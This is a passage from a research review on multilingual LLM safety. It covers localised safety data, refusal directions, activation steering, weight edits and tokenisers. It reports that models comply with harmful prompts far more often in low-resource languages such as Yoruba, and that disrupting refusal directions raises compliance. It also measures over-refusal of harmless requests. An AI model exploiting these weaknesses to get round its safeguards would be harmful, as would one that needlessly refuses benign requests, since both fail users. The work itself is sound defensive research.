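Neuwinger and colleagues also used MSafeTemp for training. They fine-tuned several models on refusals, answers to harmless prompts and general instructions, then trained each one with DPO on preference pairs it had generated itself. The table shows the released models before and after both stages. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

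| Model | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Harmless twins refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

All four models became safer, and both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests. Much of Olmo's safety gain came from refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Its over-refusal rate reached 28.4% after fine-tuning, and DPO lowered it only to 19.8%.

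Every model got worse at maths, and nearly all of the loss came from fine-tuning. The team suspects that the quality of the general instruction data was partly responsible, in which case better data might avoid the loss. MMLU scores changed less, and Apertus-8B's stayed the same.

The gains were almost as large in the 16 test languages missing from the training data, but many of these have close relatives in it. Bosnian is nearly the same language as Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Basque and Georgian have no such relatives, so their results would be a stronger test than the average.

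These results don't show that local names helped, because the main comparison is between models before and after training, not between localised and merely translated data. The training and test prompts also come from the same procedure, so the models may have become especially good at telling apart twins of this kind.

### Training on text from Singaporean forums

Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore, mixes English with words and grammar from Malay, Tamil and several varieties of Chinese. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, built harmful and harmless prompts around real posts from a local forum and Singaporean sections of Reddit. The rest of the work was largely automated. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, using a list of harmful Singlish terms, and automatic classifiers graded the results.

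The model was SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to South-East Asian languages. A comparison of training methods showed most of the harmless prompts' value. DPO could not use them because each came with only one answer, so the team also used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

| Training | Toxic replies to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
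|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| SFT, then DPO on harmful prompts | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then KTO on both kinds | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the preference stage included harmless prompts. Including them cut the share of harmless requests the model refused from nearly a third to 1%. This is strong evidence that preference training on refusals alone causes over-refusal. It also suggests a weakness in many of the translated safety datasets described earlier, in which the better answer is always a refusal.

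Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, but that figure matches the refusal rate. Toxic replies fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. Even 8.7% is oddly high for a model that refuses 99.6% of harmful prompts, and the toxicity detector may be flagging refusals that repeat an offensive word.

The training also reduced toxic replies on an English benchmark from 19.5% to 5.9%, so the effects of training on a local variety can carry over to standard English. The team argues that translated data would have missed mixed and fast-changing expressions. This is plausible, particularly since the Singaporean moderation system that Lemofouet and colleagues cite did worse with naive translations. But the comparison included no models trained on translated text, so it doesn't measure how much the authentic posts added.

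### Universal rules and local ones

Zhao and colleagues defend transferring English safety behaviour on the grounds that the rules are the same everywhere. Some of the evidence supports them. MSafeTemp's raters accepted nine in ten of the harmful labels that came from English originals, and most items in *Pak3H* needed no adaptation. Shared rules also keep users from getting weaker safeguards just because they write in Hausa.

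One argument for local rules is that outsiders don't recognise some harms. Lucas and colleagues give caste-based slurs and sectarian incitement as examples, and warn that a model may mistake an ordinary question about religious practice for extremism. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha and colleagues collected harmful prompts in several languages, and human annotators marked each harm as global or local.

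Lucas and colleagues build on that distinction. They would apply universal rules to a small set of extreme harms, such as child abuse material and instructions for weapons, and let affected communities decide the rest. They would also measure false refusals against what each community considers legitimate, so developers couldn't satisfy the rules by refusing everything.

Deciding who speaks for a community is difficult. Lucas and colleagues cite a finding by Freedom House, which monitors civil liberties, that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. A government could present its censorship as a local standard. Lucas and colleagues propose letting the people affected decide, with the right to refuse, and point to Māori communities in New Zealand that kept control of their language data. This approach works best where a community has institutions it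 trusts.

Language is also a poor guide to which local rules apply. *Pak3H* replaces the American constitution with Pakistan's, which suits a user in Karachi but not the many Urdu speakers in India. To apply the right rules, a model would need the user's location, either from context or from the user.

Much of the localisation in these studies can work under the same rules across languages. A model that learns a Hausa slur can apply the same ban on harassment that it applies in English, and one that learns Pakistani law can give better advice under the same standard of honesty. The two views conflict only when communities disagree about whether a request is harmful. MSafeTemp can't test such cases because its labels come from English. Aakanksha and colleagues' prompts come closer to testing them, and released models now handle these prompts well overall. Four such models answered only 0.5%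 to 2.1% of them unsafely before Neuwinger and colleagues trained them further. But those figures combine global and local harms, so a low average could hide failures on the local ones.

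## Studies of what happens inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. These failures need different fixes, but an unsafe-response rate doesn't distinguish between them. In open models, researchers can try to tell them apart by recording the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer.

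### Activations and directions

A language model is a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5 7B. For each token, every layer receives a vector of several thousand numbers, changes it and passes it on. Researchers call these numbers activations.

Each vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property of the text can correspond to a direction in that space. To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers record the activations at the end of many harmful and many harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other:

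r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the averages for English prompts were (3, 1) for harmful ones and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r, the difference between the averages, would be (2, 0), so only the first number would affect how harmful a prompt looks. A Swahili prompt at (2.8, 4) would look harmful, even though its second number, which might encode the language, is far from the English average of 1. A Swahili prompt at (1.5, 4) would look mostly harmless.

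Finding such a direction establishes only a correlation, because the model may not use it when it generates text. To test for causation, researchers strengthen or disrupt the signal along that direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### A shared space in the middle layers

One popular hypothesis divides the layers into three stages. Early layers turn the prompt into a representation that many languages share, middle layers work out the answer in that representation, and late layers put it into the user's language. If this is right, English safety training should carry over to every language whose prompts the early layers convert correctly. The model could still fail if the early layers misrepresent the request or the late layers can't express the answer in the user's language.

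The main early evidence comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), which examines Llama 2 with the logit lens. A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, to show which words are most probable at each layer. Each prompt called for an answer in a known language, such as the Chinese word for the French *fleur* (flower). In the middle layers, the vectors were close to English words, even though neither the question nor the answer was in English.

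*Do Llamas Work in English?* favours the interpretation that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because English dominates the training data. On this view, the model isn't necessarily translating everything into English. The logit lens only reads activations, so it can't show that the model needs the English-leaning stage to reach its answer.

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examines the output stage, where the model expresses a concept in the target language. It tests word translation from three source languages into 36 target languages, and separates errors where the model never found the right concept from errors where it found the concept but not the word. The second kind made up more than half of the errors in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1, and was a particular problem in low-resource target languages. Since word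 translation mostly consists of finding the right word, the share would probably be lower for tasks that require more reasoning.

A failure in generating Swahili text could explain a clumsy or irrelevant reply, but not a fluent harmful one. To explain the harmful reply, researchers have to look at how the model represents the request and what triggers a refusal.

### Refusal directions in 14 languages

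In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and measured the direction between the two groups inside the model for each language. The directions were nearly parallel, so harmful and harmless prompts differ inside the model in much the same way in German as in English.

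Causal tests supported this. When the team disrupted the signal measured in English, refusals fell sharply in the other languages too. When they strengthened it, Gemma-2 9B stopped answering harmful prompts altogether in most languages, but in Yoruba it still answered 28%, down from 58%.

If the directions match, something else must explain why models refuse less often outside English. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in other languages. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For one prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. Its score is

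s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the team averages this over all prompts. Zero means that the groups overlap completely, and 1 is the maximum. A score of 0.50 means that a prompt is typically half as far from its own group as from the other, and at 0.22 it is 78% as far.

The paper reports silhouette scores for five of the languages. The table lists them alongside the share of 572 harmful prompts that each model complied with.

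| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Llama 3.1 8B, complied | Qwen2.5 7B, separation | Qwen2.5 7B, complied | Gemma-2 9B, separation | Gemma-2 9B, complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
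| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

English has the highest separation in all three models, as the explanation predicts. In Gemma, compliance with harmful prompts also rises with each drop in separation. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest separation and is by far the least safe language. Llama separates the two groups better in Yoruba than in German, yet complies with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Poor separation, at least as measured by the silhouette score, therefore can't be the main reason for the failures in Yoruba.

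Wang and colleagues note that the harmful Yoruba prompts lie close together but not far from the harmless ones. The silhouette score is a ratio, so tight groups can score well even when the distance between them is small. For example, if a prompt's average distance is 1 to the others in its group and 1.5 to those in the other group in Yoruba, but 10 and 12.8 in German, Yoruba scores 0.33 and German 0.22, although the German groups are much farther apart. If a model refuses only when a prompt lies beyond some fixed point along the refusal direction, it could refuse in German and comply in Yoruba.

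In one experiment that fits this idea, the team took harmful prompts that the models had answered and shifted their activations towards those of refused prompts. The models then refused nearly all of them. The position of a prompt's activations therefore affects whether the model refuses, but the experiment doesn't explain why the activations of Yoruba prompts are where they are.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

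Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5 14B, with three more languages: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Tajik, a form of Persian written in Cyrillic; and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The last column of the table shows compliance after strengthening the English refusal signal.

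| Language | Separation | Complied | Complied, English signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% | |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

In the larger model from the same family, the languages rank in almost the same order on separation and compliance. Yoruba, which Qwen2.5 7B separated better than German, now scores near the bottom. These results support the explanation that the smaller model's results contradicted. Each comparison covers only five languages, so the relationship may depend on the model or on which languages were sampled.

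In the causal test, strengthening the English signal reduced compliance with harmful prompts in all three new languages, but to different degrees. It removed nearly all the compliance in Belarusian and about half in Bashkir and Tajik. In percentage points, the effect was largest in Bashkir and Tajik, where compliance fell by 47 and 49 points, but the model still answered two in five harmful prompts. These tests used only harmful prompts, so they don't show how many harmless requests the model would refuse with the signal strengthened.

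Only the Belarusian refusal direction was parallel to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one in layer 30, which Ivanova used for the main comparison. However, the Bashkir signal lined up better with English in layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal did in layers 20 to 25. Looking at only one layer can therefore make a signal seem missing when it is in a different layer.

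Ivanova concludes that signals measured in Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusals in any language. That is too strong for Tajik, because disrupting the Tajik signal raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%. The conclusion fits Bashkir better, but the Bashkir translations are the least certain. Ivanova checked Google's translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik. Garbled prompts could cause poor separation, and also high compliance, since the grader counts any reply other than a refusal as compliance. In Belarusian, 24.7% of replies counted as compliance, but only 16% were harmful.

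Whether languages share a refusal signal also depends on the model family. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds that sharing breaks down in models whose features vary more by language for harmless requests than for harmful ones. It also finds that languages share the most in the middle layers, while the safety signals are strongest in other layers.

### How much of the English signal remains

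Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, pairs corrected translations of harmful English prompts with localised versions by native speakers. The team measured the refusal direction in each language and calculated how much of the English one it contains:

retained signal = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

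The dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The retained signal is 100% if the two vectors are identical, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart. It is lower when a language's vector points further away from the English one or is shorter. In Llama, the Swahili vector is about 59% as long as the English one and their cosine similarity is 0.46, so the retained signal is 27%.

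The table gives the results for the translated prompts in layer 16 of each model.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve figures are below 10%, and six are negative. Localising the prompts changed little. The translated and localised prompts moved the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996.

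The team takes this as a sign that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal. The similarity is weak evidence for that, because it was measured between two kinds of prompt in the same language, not between Hausa and English. Part of the similarity also comes from the calculation, because both directions start from the same average for harmless prompts. Anything that sets those prompts apart, such as topic or length, therefore makes the directions more alike. One Swahili reply from Mistral is more direct evidence, because it was fluent and grammatical and fully complied with the harmful request.

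The retained signal also predicts behaviour poorly. Hausa retained almost none of the English signal, yet the probability of starting with a standard refusal, averaged over the models tested, was about 3.6% in Hausa and 0.2% in each of the other three languages. These probabilities cover only a fixed list of phrases, so they understate how often the models would refuse.

Oppong and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational and that tokenisation could distort it. The models break Amharic words into many small pieces, which may scramble the representation before safety training has any effect. The use of a single layer is also a concern, given how far the Bashkir and Tajik signals had shifted.

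### Whether models recognise the harm

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models usually recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages but fail to refuse them. They extended the translated prompts of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless prompts in those six languages.

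The team measured one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in the other languages along it. They evaluated how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones using the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

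But the harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose the model refuses above a score of 5, and in English harmful prompts average 8 and harmless ones 2. If the averages in Amharic are 4 and −2, the gap is still 6 and the AUC can be as high as in English, but the model answers most of the harmful prompts. Strengthening the signal made the models refuse more often, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase. This causal result supports the idea that scores are shifted lower in those languages, which the AUC alone would not support.

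Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless prompts were too easy to tell from the harmful ones. A request for a cake recipe differs from a request for help with a crime in topic, vocabulary and usually length, so a classifier could separate them without representing harm. In their own easy comparison, prompt length alone distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.69.

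In one study, researchers trained a classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's English activations and applied it to nine other languages. For a hard test, they used XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. For example, a question about killing a computer process looks much like one about killing a person.

| Language | AUC, easy prompts | AUC, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
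| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In Amharic, the classifier did hardly better than chance on the hard prompts. The results were similar in Aya Expanse 8B, another multilingual model.

Translation quality may explain more of this than Balani and Panda allow. They translated the prompts back into English with the same system and measured how much of the original text survived. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored nearly the same, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese, so a general difference in translation quality cannot explain the contrast. However, two hard prompts often differ by only a word or two, and a mistake in those words would barely change a measure of overall similarity.

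Tokenisation is another possible explanation. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, compared with about one in Mandarin. When the analysis included both this number and a language's resource level, resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, and neither did tokenisation. Hindi is evidence against a simple link, because Qwen splits it about as finely as Amharic but still separates the hard prompts well in Hindi. The analysis covered nine languages, which is too few to establish whether tokenisation is responsible.

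The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In Aziz and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 7B refused only 4.4% of plainly harmful prompts in Amharic, although its activations distinguished them from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. The model therefore has the information to identify blatant requests but doesn't act on it, and it may lack that information in a usable form for requests that need closer reading. A fix that only makes the model more likely to refuse would probably help with blatant requests, but it could also make the model reject harmless Amharic questions that sound dangerous.

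### Strengthening the signal when it is needed

Aziz and colleagues built such a repair without changing the model's weights. A small classifier takes the model's activations as input, and when it classifies a prompt as harmful, the system strengthens the refusal signal. They trained the classifier mostly on data from high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

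Across the three models and six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose on average from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. The models still answered a third of the harmful prompts. In Gemma, 94% of these remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly judged harmless, so better recognition would fix most of them. It would not fix most of Qwen's failures, because 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged but that the model answered even with the signal strengthened.

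The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, the easy kind that Balani and Panda criticise, so the 12.7% figure may be too low for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Training the shared safety pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* looks for the parts of the network that produce refusals and trains only those. It builds on *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), which identified individual neurons that contribute to refusals in both English and another language. The later paper also traces how such neurons work together across neighbouring layers, in chains it calls safety pathways. A pathway is shared if it appears in both English and the other language.

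On translated harmful prompts, disabling the shared pathways raised Qwen3 8B's unsafe-response rate from 32.5% to 91.7%, while disabling the same number of random pathways barely changed it (32.3%). For Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the shared pathways raised the rate from 31.4% to 52.7%, and disabling random ones again made almost no difference. Both models therefore rely on the shared pathways to answer safely, though the smaller increase for Llama suggests that it also relies on other parts of the network.

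For the repair, the team fine-tuned the English safety pathways on refusals in English and in translation, which changed less than 1% of the model's parameters. On MultiJail, Llama's unsafe-response rate fell from 14.6% to 1.3% in English, from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili. The gap between Swahili and English shrank to 4.4 points, about half the gap MPO left, but the ratio of their rates rose to 4.5. The unsafe-response rate averaged 4.6% over five languages, compared with 5.3% for the method from *Who Transfers Safety?*.

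*Who Bridges Safety?* concludes that it matters where training changes the model, not how many parameters it changes. A control experiment supports this for Gemma-2 9B but much less for Llama. The table gives average unsafe-response rates on MultiJail in 12 languages.

| What the team trained | Gemma-2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9% | 31.9% |
| Random pathways | 9.6% | 9.0% |
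| Safety pathways | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Standard add-on modules | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| All parameters | 8.7% | 8.9% |

In Llama, training random pathways produced 85% of the improvement gained from training the safety pathways, so most of the improvement came from the training data rather than the choice of pathways. In Gemma, training random pathways hardly helped, but training ordinary add-on modules worked as well as training the safety pathways. So a pathway can be important for refusals without being the only place where training can improve them.

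Safety also improved in languages that the team left out of training. When they removed Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali one at a time, Gemma's average rate of unsafe responses in the missing language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali was the least safe of the five after training, at 7.3%, down from 13.0%.

### Editing a few weights directly

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* avoids training. The team looked for "safety neurons", which respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced unsafe answers in several other languages by varying amounts. The safety neurons of low-resource languages overlapped less with the English ones, which may be why amplification helped some languages less.

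The repair instead changes the weights feeding those neurons, so that a harmful Bengali prompt produces an activation pattern closer to the English one. The team chooses the change in weights, ΔW, that minimises

‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harmful and X_harmless are the layer's input activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and D is the difference between the English pattern and the current one. The first term moves harmful prompts towards the English pattern, the second penalises any effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. A further constraint restricts the edit to a few directions. The problem has an exact solution that a computer can find in one pass.

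On Qwen2.5 7B, the edit cut the average unsafe-response rate over eight languages from 11.3% to 5.0%. The rate fell from 5.1% to 1.0% in English but only from 31.3% to 19.2% in Bengali, so the Bengali rate went from 6 times the English rate to 20 times. After MPO training, the Bengali rate was 8.0%, and adding the edit lowered it to 3.5%. In Hebrew, the edit increased unsafe answers on both Llama models, from 109 to 115 and from 39 to 46 out of 313, though these increases could be due to chance.

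As with the safety pathways, the exact choice of neurons may matter less than the method implies. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the edit lowered the unsafe-response rate from 28.3% to 17.5%. Editing neurons chosen by a different published procedure instead lowered it to 14.9%.

### Over-refusal after each repair

The next table compares the three repairs. For Aziz and colleagues, the unsafe column shows the share of harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse. Only the changes within a row are comparable, because the test prompts and languages differ between rows.

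| Repair | Model | Unsafe, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened signal, Aziz and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B | 29.7% → 9.2% | 10.1% → 11.3% |
| Strengthened signal, Aziz and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 52.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% |
| Safety pathways, *Who Bridges Safety?* | Gemma-2 9B | 12.3% → 2.3% | 0.8% → 0.4% |
| Safety pathways, *Who Bridges Safety?* | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.9% → 4.6% | 6.4% → 4.0% |
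| Weight edit, *Sparse Weight Editing* | Llama 3.2 3B | 11.7% → 6.5% | not tested |
| Weight edit, *Sparse Weight Editing* | Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3% → 5.0% | not tested |

Training the safety pathways has the best results in this table, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in a third model, Qwen3 8B. XSTest is originally an English dataset, so a low score on it is weak evidence that a model will answer harmless questions in Bengali or Swahili. The team also found almost no refusals on multilingual exam questions, but those rarely sound dangerous enough to prompt one.

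After the weight edit, scores in maths and general knowledge mostly stayed close to their original levels. The second term of the formula should also limit over-refusal, but only for prompts like the ones the team used to calculate it. Those were reasoning problems, so they included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* warns that in some model families, changing safety weights can also disturb the language of the reply, because the same weights help determine which language the model uses. Maths, knowledge and safety scores might not reveal this.

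## Pretraining studies of data, tokenisers and parallel text

Strengthening a refusal signal only helps if the model understands the request. Shen and colleagues argued that this understanding is the first problem in languages such as Kamba and Igbo, because a model pretrained on too little text in a language can't learn much from safety examples in it. This is plausible given the difference in scale. The largest RefusEU mixture has about 35,000 preference pairs, probably some tens of millions of tokens, while even the small models in pretraining experiments are usually trained on between 9 and 200 billion. Shen and colleagues' own test, using the further-pretrained model ALMA, was inconclusive. Experiments that train models from scratch provide better evidence because the researchers control all the training data.

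### How much larger a model must be to add languages

All of a model's languages share its parameters, so adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each of them. Conneau and colleagues described this cost in 2020, under the name "curse of multilinguality". Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated its size as part of a project with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of each, and fitted this formula to the results:

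L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss in one language, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and L∞ is the part of it that no model can remove. K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. The other letters are constants that the team estimated. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and it grows with the number of languages because φ is 0.11. The third is the loss due to limited text. It shrinks slightly as languages are added, because ψ is −0.04, so training on one language evidently helps the model a little with the others.

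Suppose a developer has a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens in each of 10 languages, and wants to cover 40 languages equally well. With four times as many languages, the size term rises by 16% (4^0.11 is about 1.16) and the text term falls by 5%. According to Longpre and colleagues, the most compute-efficient way to restore the original loss is to make the model 1.4 times as large and the training text 2.74 times as long, which gives 2.8 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens. Each language then needs only 6.9 billion tokens, 32% less than before. Computation, which is proportional to parameters times tokens, rises by a factor of 3.8. Training four separate ten-language models would multiply it by 4, so the larger model uses up most of the computation saved by transfer between languages.

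On these figures the curse is mild, but the calculation assumes that each of the 40 languages has 6.9 billion tokens of text, and many have less. Developers can repeat the text they have in training, with diminishing returns. In the team's more general law, U tokens of text never count as more than U × (1 + 1/λ) tokens, however often the model trains on them, where λ sets how quickly the returns shrink. When the team trained models on Hindi or Swahili alone, extra computation helped less and less once the text began to repeat.

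### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues also scored how much adding a second language helps or hurts learning of the first, by comparing models trained on one language with models trained on equal parts of two. Suppose a German model reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. If a German-English model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them German, to reach the same loss in German, English has made no difference and its score is 0. If the model needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5. The team measured about 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a grid of 38 languages from experiments that used less compute.

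English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main grid, more than any other language. But most pairs interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, and Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language. How much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (r = −0.11). Scores improved with model size, so interference may be a smaller problem in models much larger than the 2-billion-parameter ones used for this grid.

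The team compared training a model for one language from scratch with continuing to train an existing multilingual model on that language. The model trained from scratch caught up only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. No low-resource language has that much text, so its developers are better off starting from a multilingual model.

### How a tokeniser splits a sentence

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 64,000 or 128,000 entries, before a model reads it. Developers usually build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. The algorithm repeatedly finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in sample text and joins them into a new piece, until the vocabulary is full. Languages that are rare in the sample text therefore end up with few long pieces.

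Take "The dog is sleeping" and its Hindi translation, कुत्ता सो रहा है (*kuttā so rahā hai*). Each has four words.

1. The computer stores both sentences as bytes. As Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. The signs of the Hindi script also take three bytes each, and many vowels are separate signs. The English sentence takes 19 bytes. The Hindi one has 13 signs and three spaces, which take 42.
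2. The tokeniser joins the bytes into the longest pieces it knows. If its sample text was mostly English, it probably knows all four English words, so the English sentence becomes four tokens.
3. The same tokeniser may have seen just enough Hindi to join the three bytes of each sign, but not to join signs into words. The Hindi sentence then becomes 16 tokens. With no Hindi in the sample it could take all 42, and with plenty it might take four.

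If a sentence takes four tokens in English and 16 in Hindi, a model that reads 2,048 tokens at a time can fit 512 such sentences in English and 128 in Hindi. A billion training tokens also hold only a quarter as much content in Hindi as in English. Real differences can be larger. Balani and Panda found that Qwen2.5 uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original.

Languages would still need different numbers of tokens for the same content if each had its own tokeniser. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each for one of 97 languages. Some languages needed many more tokens than others, even with the same vocabulary size and the same amount and content of text. The differences shrank when the team chose a suitable vocabulary size for each language or changed the rules on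 where one token must end and the next begin.

### Whether a fairer tokeniser closes the gap

If bad tokenisation causes the gap between languages, a better tokeniser should narrow it. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) tested this by training 39 models with a billion parameters each. Some were trained on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, and others on English plus one of the other four. They always used a vocabulary of 64,000 entries but built it from 419, 20, five or two languages, with fewer languages leaving more entries for each.

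With more vocabulary entries, every bilingual model predicted text better, and English and German sentences became similar to their translations earlier in the network. The first layer in which at least 90% of sentences were closest to their own translation was layer 10 with the two-language tokeniser and layer 13 with the 419-language one.

Models with the two-language tokeniser also shared more factual knowledge between languages. To measure this, the team disabled the 100 neurons that contributed most to a fact in one language and recorded the damage to the same fact in the other. After subtracting the damage from disabling neurons for unrelated facts, they calculated this as a share of the damage from disabling the other language's own neurons. With the 419-language tokeniser, the share was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. The two-language tokeniser raised these figures to 0.56 and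 0.33, but hardly changed the one for Chinese.

None of this made English more helpful to the other languages. Whichever tokeniser the team used, training on English as well improved the model's French, left its German about the same and made its Arabic and Chinese slightly worse. Bad tokenisation therefore doesn't fully explain the disadvantage of a different script. Researchers also can't take more similar representations as proof of better transfer, including when they evaluate safety methods that make the representations of translated prompts more similar.

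All five of those languages have plenty of text. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, included languages with less. They trained 123 models of up to 1.27 billion parameters with 54 tokenisers and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. The choice of tokeniser mattered most in languages with the least training text. Leaving any of the 31 languages out of the tokeniser's sample text made the model worse in that language. Extending the sample from six large languages to all 31 improved predictions in 30 of them and did not measurably worsen those in English.

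However, giving small languages more than their usual share of the sample made results worse. When Meister and colleagues gave every language except English an equal share, the average result for the 15 smallest languages worsened in all five comparisons. They then reversed the shares, so that the languages with the least training text had the most sample text. Tamil, which received the largest share, worsened more than any other language, by 0.267 bits per byte (the average amount of information the model lacks to predict each byte). They suspect that the model was trained on too little Tamil text to learn how to use all its new Tamil tokens. Consistent with this, the damage was only about half as large when the model was trained on a bigger collection without repeating any text.

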